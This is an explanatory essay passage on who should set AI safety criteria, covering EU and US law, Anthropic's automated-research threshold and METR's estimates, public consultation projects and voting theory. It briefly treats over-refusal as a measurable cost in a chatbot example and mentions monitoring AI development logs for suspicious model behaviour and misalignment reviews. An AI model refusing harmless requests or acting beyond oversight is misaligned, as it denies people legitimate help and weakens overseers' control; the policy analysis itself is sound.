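A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

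For each systemic risk, a company that signs does the following:

1. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. (If tiers don't suit the risk, the company can define other criteria.)
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for mistakes in its own assessment.
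3. It continues to develop or release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't specify when any of these risks becomes unacceptable. Two developers could set their highest acceptable risk tier at quite different levels and both comply, as long as each can justify its choice.

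Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Officials can therefore reject the limit a developer has set on acceptable risk. They would need their own view of how much risk is too much, since the Act sets no numerical limit for them either.

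### California

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three US state bills, in California, New York and Michigan, that would require large developers to publish their safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach. California's bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

California's legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer then sets, publishes and follows its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its published framework, but not because the framework is too weak. A company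 that commits to strict, exact thresholds therefore runs more legal risk than one whose thresholds are vague.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the definitions in the state laws with one in an early federal draft, which didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If an AI model helped 60 people each commit one murder, the federal draft's definition could cover the combined deaths, but California's wouldn't.

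### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would normally decide what counts as too dangerous.

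Developers would still mostly set the criteria for AI systems under the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would step in only when it wanted to stop a particular model.

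Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would have to decide in advance what is safe enough to approve.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would divide the job of setting criteria. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, so courts would help set the standard case by case, after harm had occurred. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

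Supporters of auditing don't think legislators should write the criteria. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them won't work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. But auditors need criteria to audit against, and if developers choose their auditors and no outside body sets the criteria, developers have a reason to pick lenient auditors.

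Commenting on a blueprint for American AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a requirement to pass a government evaluation before release is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch.

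### One developer's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of criteria written by a developer. It is a voluntary framework, separate from the documents the company uses to comply with laws such as SB 53. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, because this could lead to other dangerous capabilities very quickly.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. For this second case, let r be the current rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, r₁ the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and r₂ the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations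 of models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that

r ≥ 2 × max(r₁, r₂).

It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend is likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training runs use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate makes the yearly gain 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

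Doubling the overall pace of AI progress is very different from doubling how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but that doesn't mean the company has passed the threshold for doubled progress six times over. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers would need to be. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for total progress to double. If their improvement depends equally on labour L and on computing power for experiments C, its rate is proportional to √(L × C). Without more computing power, effective labour would have to grow by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about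 ten because researchers find the easy improvements first.

Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set the "critical" level for the same danger at AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, or at an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

### Measuring the acceleration

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

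In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

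METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, using data on unreleased models and about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The results, published on 5 November, use Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
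| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising |

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

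It is unclear whether this met the threshold, because the policy doesn't specify an index or how sure the company has to be. The central estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of two, while the upper end of the interval, 2.8, is well over it. When the delivery robot's makers were unsure of a collision risk, they had to meet the limit at the upper end of the range. The same rule here would have counted the threshold as met. The choice of method also makes at least as much difference as uncertainty in the models' scores, but the interval covers only the latter.

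Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

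Measurement is also getting harder. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this threshold had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a similar problem with METR's evaluations of public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

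### Acting on it

Anthropic announced the result in a filing for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it might "imminently" meet it. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

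The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. That rule is sensible because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after it has happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the forecasts METR saw were among the redacted material. The filing doesn't give a date for the doubling or name the models Anthropic expects to cause it.

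Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans mostly to monitor and secure AI research rather than slow it down. It plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI systems to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and write reports for outsiders to review. It also planned to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, before it declared the threshold met.

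The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further by proposing principles for legislation and describing voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace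 the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Setting a criterion, measuring a system against it and acting on the result are separate steps. For an aircraft, the regulator sets the limit, the manufacturer does the calculations, and the regulator decides whether the aircraft may fly. Anthropic took all three steps itself, with METR as an outside check on the measurement.

### Which criteria could a verifier check?

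Few of these criteria are precise enough for formal verification. One that comes close is the 14-day wait. If each step is a day, the rule for any one frontier model is

G (trained ⇒ G≤14 ¬capability_research),

where G≤14 means "at every step for the next 14 days". A runtime monitor could check this against the logs that Anthropic plans to keep. Somebody would first have to decide which uses count as capability research. Fixing a bug in the training code might count, and so might writing a test that a later model trains on.

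| Criterion | What is already exact | What somebody still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's cap on refunds | The amount | Almost nothing, if every refund goes through the check |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The number of days | Which models advance the frontier, and which research counts |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | The factor of two | The index, the baseline and the required confidence |
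| SB 53's catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | How probable a "material" risk is, and how much a model must contribute |
| Article 9 of the AI Act | Nothing about the level of risk | The metric, the limit and who judges |

Legislators could fill the gap in SB 53 by capping the yearly probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. That cap would be easy to write as a formula, but checking that an AI system meets it would require a world model that covers everyone who might misuse the system, and nobody has one.

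Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy calls for "strong arguments" instead. If it had written a benchmark score into the policy in 2025, that benchmark might well have saturated by now. But "strong" isn't a definite standard, so someone has to judge each argument.

### Should developers decide?

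The best argument for letting developers set the criteria is that they know the most. METR's estimate, for example, depended on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. A regulator without access to unreleased models could have missed the acceleration.

Developers can also move faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months the same year. But developers can loosen a threshold as quickly as they can tighten it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a frontier developer that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will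 change the threshold or find some way to ignore it, though he would rather the developer honoured it anyway.

A developer has a conflict of interest in judging its own model, because finding it too dangerous means losing sales and falling behind competitors. Anthropic is open about the effect of competition on its policy. Earlier versions committed it to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but its rivals' behaviour still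 affects how much risk it will impose on everyone else.

Outside reviewers can reduce the conflict only as far as the company lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. The company now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That access should improve the measurements, but it won't give the evaluators a say in where the threshold lies.

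Even a developer with perfect knowledge and no conflict of interest would lack a mandate to set the criteria, because nobody elected it and most of the people its models could harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Anthropic concedes much of this in its own policy, which states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. A national regulator could do this with more authority than a company, but it would answer to only one country's voters.

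## Could the people affected set the criteria?

A specification mixes facts with value judgements. Engineers can measure how often a delivery robot hits someone on a slow crossing, but they can't measure how many collisions a faster parcel is worth. An engineer's opinion on that counts for no more than that of a pedestrian, who takes the risk and may never order anything. The baseline in a definition of harm and the value placed on an hour's delay are also value judgements. Ammann accepts this in ARIA's 2026 plan and asks how the people affected by such choices can come to see them as legitimate.

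Few people want AI companies to make these choices alone. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. These results count against company control, but they don't show that people want a public vote on every threshold.

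One objection to public decisions is that people lack the competence to make them. Most people have little feel for the difference between 0.003 and 0.0003, and fewer can read temporal logic. They may not need these skills if engineers describe the consequences of each option, such as three collisions a day across the fleet. In the British workshops on self-driving cars, people supported the proposed standard more strongly once they understood that it required better driving than average. So people can judge a standard when somebody explains it, but a poll of first reactions may be worth little.

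The time and money needed to consult people are a bigger problem. Self-driving cars in one city may need about 200 rules, and developers often replace an AI model within months. Organisers would have to pick the few questions on which people's values differ, which gives them power over the result. They can also influence the result by choosing the participants and how to combine their answers. Participants can manipulate it too, by exaggerating their views or recruiting supporters.

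### Asking the public about chatbots

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed 1,127 statements online and cast about 38,000 votes on them. The organisers kept statements with broad support across the main opinion groups and rewrote them as principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own.

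Anthropic then trained two comparable experimental models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. They did equally well on language and mathematics, but the first showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic later added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its products.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.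 The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the AI model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidance on political content. It did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. A reasonable argument for caution was that participants had judged one conversation at a time, and someone might accept one tailored political message but object to a million of them. But OpenAI never asked the participants about that, or whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

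*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 15,000 criteria from the same study for what a good answer should do or avoid, many of them in participants' own words. Some contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for the Islamic context. The team also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per question, and acknowledges that this version often reflects the dominant views.

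The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so they predicted the group's view better than any one member's. OpenAI released the criteria as a way to measure models, not as rules for them.

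Anthropic has consulted far more people, but about broader questions. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Neither these interviews nor the American survey asked people to choose a rule for Claude.

| Project | People consulted | Effect on the company's rules | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | One added principle | Less bias in an experimental model |
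| OpenAI's collective alignment study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some revised wording, after internal review | Not measured |
| CoVal | Mostly people from OpenAI's earlier study | None reported | None; the criteria score existing models |
| Anthropic's survey and interviews | 51,993 Americans and 80,508 Claude users | None reported | None reported |

The companies kept the final decision in every case. If participants' answers were binding on a company, the method of combining them would matter much more.

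### Combining three limits

Suppose the delivery robot's makers have proved that the probability of a collision on a trip with three slow crossings is at most 0.0036, after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Older residents would accept a limit of 0.001, other residents 0.003 and customers 0.0075. The town could use the mean of these limits or the median, which is the middle one.

| Limits reported | Mean | Passes under the mean? | Median | Passes under the median? |
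|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.0075 (all truthful) | 0.0038 | yes | 0.003 | no |
| 0, 0.003, 0.0075 (older residents report 0) | 0.0035 | no | 0.003 | no |
| 0, 0.003, 0.01 (customers exaggerate too) | 0.0043 | yes | 0.003 | no |

If the limit is the mean of the reports, older residents can keep the robot off the road by falsely reporting 0. Customers can respond by exaggerating too, and they will outweigh the residents' reports, because nobody can report a limit below 0 but customers can go as high as 1. The reports would soon no longer show what anyone accepts.

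No group gains by lying under the median if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each group has one ideal limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Older residents want a limit below the median of 0.003. Reporting a different limit below 0.003 doesn't change the median, and reporting one above it can only raise it, which is worse for them. The same reasoning applies in reverse to customers, and the group in the middle already has the limit it wants.

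Preferences aren't always single-peaked. In the original model, a limit of 0.003 allowed one fast crossing, while 0.001 kept the robot in the depot. Suppose customers would rather have no robot than one that makes only one fast crossing, because it blocks the pavement and still delivers late. They can then gain by falsely reporting 0 instead of 0.0075, because the median falls from 0.003 to 0.001 and the robot stays in the depot.

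A biased choice of voters can skew the median too. If the company counts customers in three districts as three groups, the five limits are 0.001, 0.003 and three of 0.0075, so the median rises from 0.003 to 0.0075. The median also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each group. The older residents could lower their true limit to one in a million without changing the result.

### Arrow's theorem

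There may be no middle option when people choose between whole plans, such as fast robots, slow robots or no robots, rather than points on a scale.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older residents | None | Slow | Fast |
| Other residents | Slow | Fast | None |
| Customers | Fast | None | Slow |

Two of the three groups prefer no robots to slow ones, two prefer slow to fast, and two prefer fast to none. Whatever the town chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The order of voting decides the outcome. If the town first votes between slow and fast, slow wins and then loses to none. If it first votes between fast and none, fast wins and then loses to slow.

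In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. Consider any rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever rankings they submit. Suppose it satisfies two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence.** The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.

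Then the rule is a dictatorship. There is one person whose preference between any two options always prevails.

A short proof starts with everyone ranking B last, so unanimity puts B last in the collective ranking. People then move B to the top of their rankings, one person at a time. While everyone ranks B first or last, B must also be first or last in the collective ranking. Otherwise, the collective ranking would place some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Everyone could then move C above A without changing how they compare either option with B. By independence, A would still be at least as high as C collectively, but by unanimity C would be above A, which is a contradiction.

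So one person's move, say Dana's, lifts B from last to first. Suppose Dana now ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone who moved before Dana has B first and everyone after has B last. A beats B, as it did just before Dana's move, and B beats C, as it did just after. A therefore beats C, even if everyone else prefers C. Repeating the argument with a different option in place of B shows that Dana also decides the pairs that include B.

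Fair collective decisions are still possible under the theorem, but they require giving up one of its conditions. The median avoids the theorem by working only for single-peaked preferences. A town could also ask how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but that again gives people a reason to exaggerate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved a similar result about lying. If a voting rule leaves nothing to chance, can produce at least three different winners and accepts any rankings, either it is a dictatorship or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

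### Bargaining

Instead of voting, the groups could negotiate. John Nash, also in 1950, proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, compared with what each would have if the talks failed. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No other outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
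- The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the result.

Let r be the robot's limit in thousandths, and suppose there will be no robots without an agreement. The company gains r − 1.5 and residents gain 6 − r, because they like cheap deliveries but not collisions. The product (r − 1.5) × (6 − r) is largest when r is 3.75, so the agreed limit is 0.00375 and the robot passes.

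But suppose the law already lets the company operate with a limit of 0.0055. Any lower limit would be worse for the company and any higher one worse for the residents, so the limit stays at 0.0055. Nash's method divides the gains from an agreement but takes the starting position as given, so it can't resolve a complaint from residents that the company should never have had permission to impose that risk.

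### Voting rules inside AI training

Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, should guide AI alignment. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the pooled judgements. When people disagree, the method of pooling determines whose view prevails, so developers are using a kind of voting rule whether they intend to or not. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately who gives feedback, what to ask them and how to combine their judgements.

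The method used to combine people's ratings can have large effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the disagreements between raters reduced toxic output by about 53% more than replacing them with the majority's verdict. People also disagree a lot. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than language models' answers did.

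*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a whole AI system as a voting rule, with stakeholders as voters and outputs as candidates. Many current systems either ignore the voters or give them no way to vote, which the paper compares to an extreme form of dictatorship.

### ARIA's research

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of its Safeguarded AI programme. It asked how different groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and which voting or bargaining methods could handle irreconcilable differences. It also asked how to find out which societal risk curves people would support. ARIA funded six teams, including one on deliberation and one on combining preferences about safety.

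Several results from 2026 on combining preferences address cases where a customer or regulator cannot or will not reveal an exact limit but can still say whether a particular proposal is acceptable. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot.

| Version | Harmful replies to risky requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
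|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 15% |
| Permissive | 0.9% | 3% |
| Mixture, 55% cautious | 0.46% | 9.6% |

The developer's safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Neither the cautious version nor the permissive version meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one and the rest to the permissive one does.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to find such a mixture from yes-or-no answers. The algorithm proposes a mixture, and if somebody rejects it, asks that person about other mixtures until it finds their exact limit. It then proposes a mixture that respects all the limits found so far. It ends with either a mixture everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. With two versions, ten questions are enough to find one person's limit to within a tenth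 of a percentage point of the traffic.

Suppose a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%. The cautious version must handle at least 75% of conversations to meet this cap, but the customer's limit allows at most 58.3%, so no mixture satisfies everyone. Teh and Goldberg measure how far a mixture is from each party's limit and minimise a combination of those distances. Minimising the largest distance gives the cautious version 66.7% of conversations, midway between the two limits, which results in 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals.

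The result may not be fair. The calculation gives equal weight to a regulator's limit on harm and a customer's limit on inconvenience, unless somebody gives one of them more. It can also reward lying. If the customer pretends to reject any mixture that sends more than 50% of conversations to the cautious version, that version's share falls to 62.5%, which is closer to what the customer wants.

The research does help with the cost objection. Finding a mixture that everyone accepts takes more questions as the number of people grows. Teh and Goldberg can instead find their compromise by questioning a random sample, and under mild conditions the number of questions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on population size. Organisers could also afford to inform the sample's members properly before questioning them.

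### Who gets a say, and who gets a veto?

A company's customers are the easiest people to consult, but they aren't the only ones affected. In Anthropic's American survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Consulting only users would therefore understate the worry. The delivery robot also affects pedestrians who never order anything, drivers passing through and couriers who lose work to it. Small children are at risk too, and somebody else has to speak for them. A general-purpose AI model could affect everyone.

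Giving everyone affected an equal vote can still be unfair when the risks are unequal. One remedy is to give a veto to those who bear the most risk. But if each of the three groups could veto any limit above its own, the strictest group's limit of 0.001 would always apply, and no robot would leave the depot. A group could also use its veto to demand payment for risks it didn't mind.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), another ARIA-funded paper, proposes giving groups of voters a veto power that grows with their size. Each voter ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. With ten options, a quarter of the voters can block the two that they all rank lowest, if they all find both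 unacceptable.

This protects minorities but can let through options that hardly anyone supports. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose a version that compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with all voters. If a quarter object and everyone else approves, the ratio is one third, and the objectors can block their three lowest-ranked options. If more people object to an option than approve of it, the objectors can always block it, so nothing passes without the approval of at least half the voters.

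Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, one of which came from OpenAI's study, where participants could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, a simple majority rule approved at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block. The first veto rule approved answers without majority support in 52 cases. The combined rule made neither mistake. These tests assume that people vote truthfully, and the researchers leave the effect of strategic voting to future work.

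But these vetoes depend on the number of people in a group, not on how much danger they are in. In the earlier robot fleet example, 2,000 of the 20,000 people who used the roads bore half the risk. With ten options, they could block none under the first rule and, if everyone else approved, only their least favourite under the second. If votes counted in proportion to risk, they would have half the votes and could block their four lowest-ranked options under the first rule. Somebody would then have to estimate each person's risk, and the company would have a reason to dispute the estimates.

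### Rights that no vote may remove

Some protections shouldn't depend on whether the people who need them can win or block a vote. The 2,000 people most at risk from the fleet each had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 33,000 for everyone else. The other 18,000 might therefore approve a plan that put an intolerable risk on their neighbours. More deliberation might change their minds, but the neighbours' safety shouldn't depend on whether it does.

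The town can prevent this by setting limits before the vote and letting people choose only among plans that respect them. For example, it could give every resident the protection of the British guideline for members of the public, a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000. For each resident i, the specification would then include

P≤0.0001 [ F≤1 year death_i ].

A plan must satisfy this formula for every resident, however popular the plan is. Checking this requires a world model that distinguishes between residents, because the average risk of about 1 in 18,000 would pass. The formula could also rule out plans that look generous. If the company switched to three slow crossings and halved everyone's risk, the 2,000 would still face a risk of about 1 in 7,300, so the company would also have to change its routes or send out fewer robots.

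Somebody still has to decide which protections have this status. A legislature or a constitution can make that decision binding on everyone, as the EU did when it banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A company can also make some rules less open to public opinion. OpenAI, for example, is less likely to adopt the public's suggestions for the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec. Some of those rules may well protect people, but they aren't rights if the company can remove them at will.

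## How are the criteria changed once a system is in use?

A limit that everyone in town accepted may not suit the delivery robot a year later. There may have been an accident, or new data about the roads. The makers may have released a better robot, or people may have changed their minds. The fault often lies in the robot or in the world model, so changing the limit isn't always the right response.

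### What needs repair?

A large fleet can stay within the 0.003 limit and still have collisions every day, so one more collision doesn't show that anything has failed. Somebody has to find out what caused it. If the brakes were worn, the makers should repair the robot. If the brakes worked but the model left out the wet leaves covering the road, the makers should correct the model and check the plan again. If the robot did what the specification allowed, such as stopping across a wheelchair ramp, the specification needs a new rule.

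OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an incident that required a fix to the system but no change to the rules for acceptable content. In June 2025, automated monitoring detected more flagged content from a new version of the o4-mini model, and the company withdrew that version within a week of its release.

New evidence is usually a reason to change the model. Ammann's plan for ARIA includes tools that check whether observations still fit the model while a system runs. Suppose the robots always cross slowly, and the model gives a collision probability of 0.0015 per trip. In a week of 7,000 trips, the makers should expect about 10 collisions. If they count 21, the model is probably wrong, because if it were correct, there would be at least that many in only about 3 weeks out of 1,000. But 21 collisions in 7,000 trips is a rate of 0.003, so the fleet may still be within its limit. If better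 data put the risk at 0.0036, the makers would have to improve the robots or take them off the road. Raising the limit to 0.004 would also bring the fleet within it, but the data are not evidence that people will accept more collisions.

A more capable system may need rules that earlier systems did not need. For example, if the next robot can open doors, a limit on road collisions does not cover whose house it may enter. Capability can also make a rule unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of advice that earlier models should show their working before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training.

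Sometimes only people's views change. Residents who accepted a limit of 0.003 when the robots were a novelty might want 0.002 once the robots pass every few minutes. The old model and measurements are then still correct, and only the criterion has to change.

### Which proofs survive?

Let B be the set of behaviours that a system can show in the world model, and S the set that the specification accepts. A proof shows that B ⊆ S. If a new specification S′ accepts everything that S did, then B ⊆ S ⊆ S′, so the old proof still works. If S′ accepts less, the old proof may not be enough. Limits on probability work the same way, since a risk below 0.003 is also below 0.005.

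| Change | Does the old proof still work? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limit | Yes | The limit rises to 0.005, and one fast crossing still passes at 0.002998 |
| Tighter limit | Only if the proved risk is below the new limit | The limit falls to 0.002; three slow crossings pass at 0.0015, but one fast crossing now fails |
| Extra requirement | Yes, but the new requirement needs its own proof | The robot must also never block a wheelchair ramp |
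| Extra assumption | Yes, but it covers fewer situations | The proof now applies only in dry weather |
| Dropped assumption | Often not | Without the assumption that at most one driver in three is distracted, the worst case for three slow crossings rises from 0.002999 to 0.0075 |
| New definition | Not automatically | "Collision" now includes hitting a dog |

It therefore helps to store the verifier's calculated risk along with its verdict. If the makers kept only the verdict, they would have to check every plan again each time the risk limit fell.

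Loosening one rule can also break a proof about another. The proof that the robot stops before the kerb depends on a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so the backup controller takes over once the kerb is less than 1.275 metres away. If the makers raise the top speed to 2 metres per second and change nothing else, the robot could stop about 0.9 metres into the road. To prevent this, the backup would have to take over at 2.2 metres.

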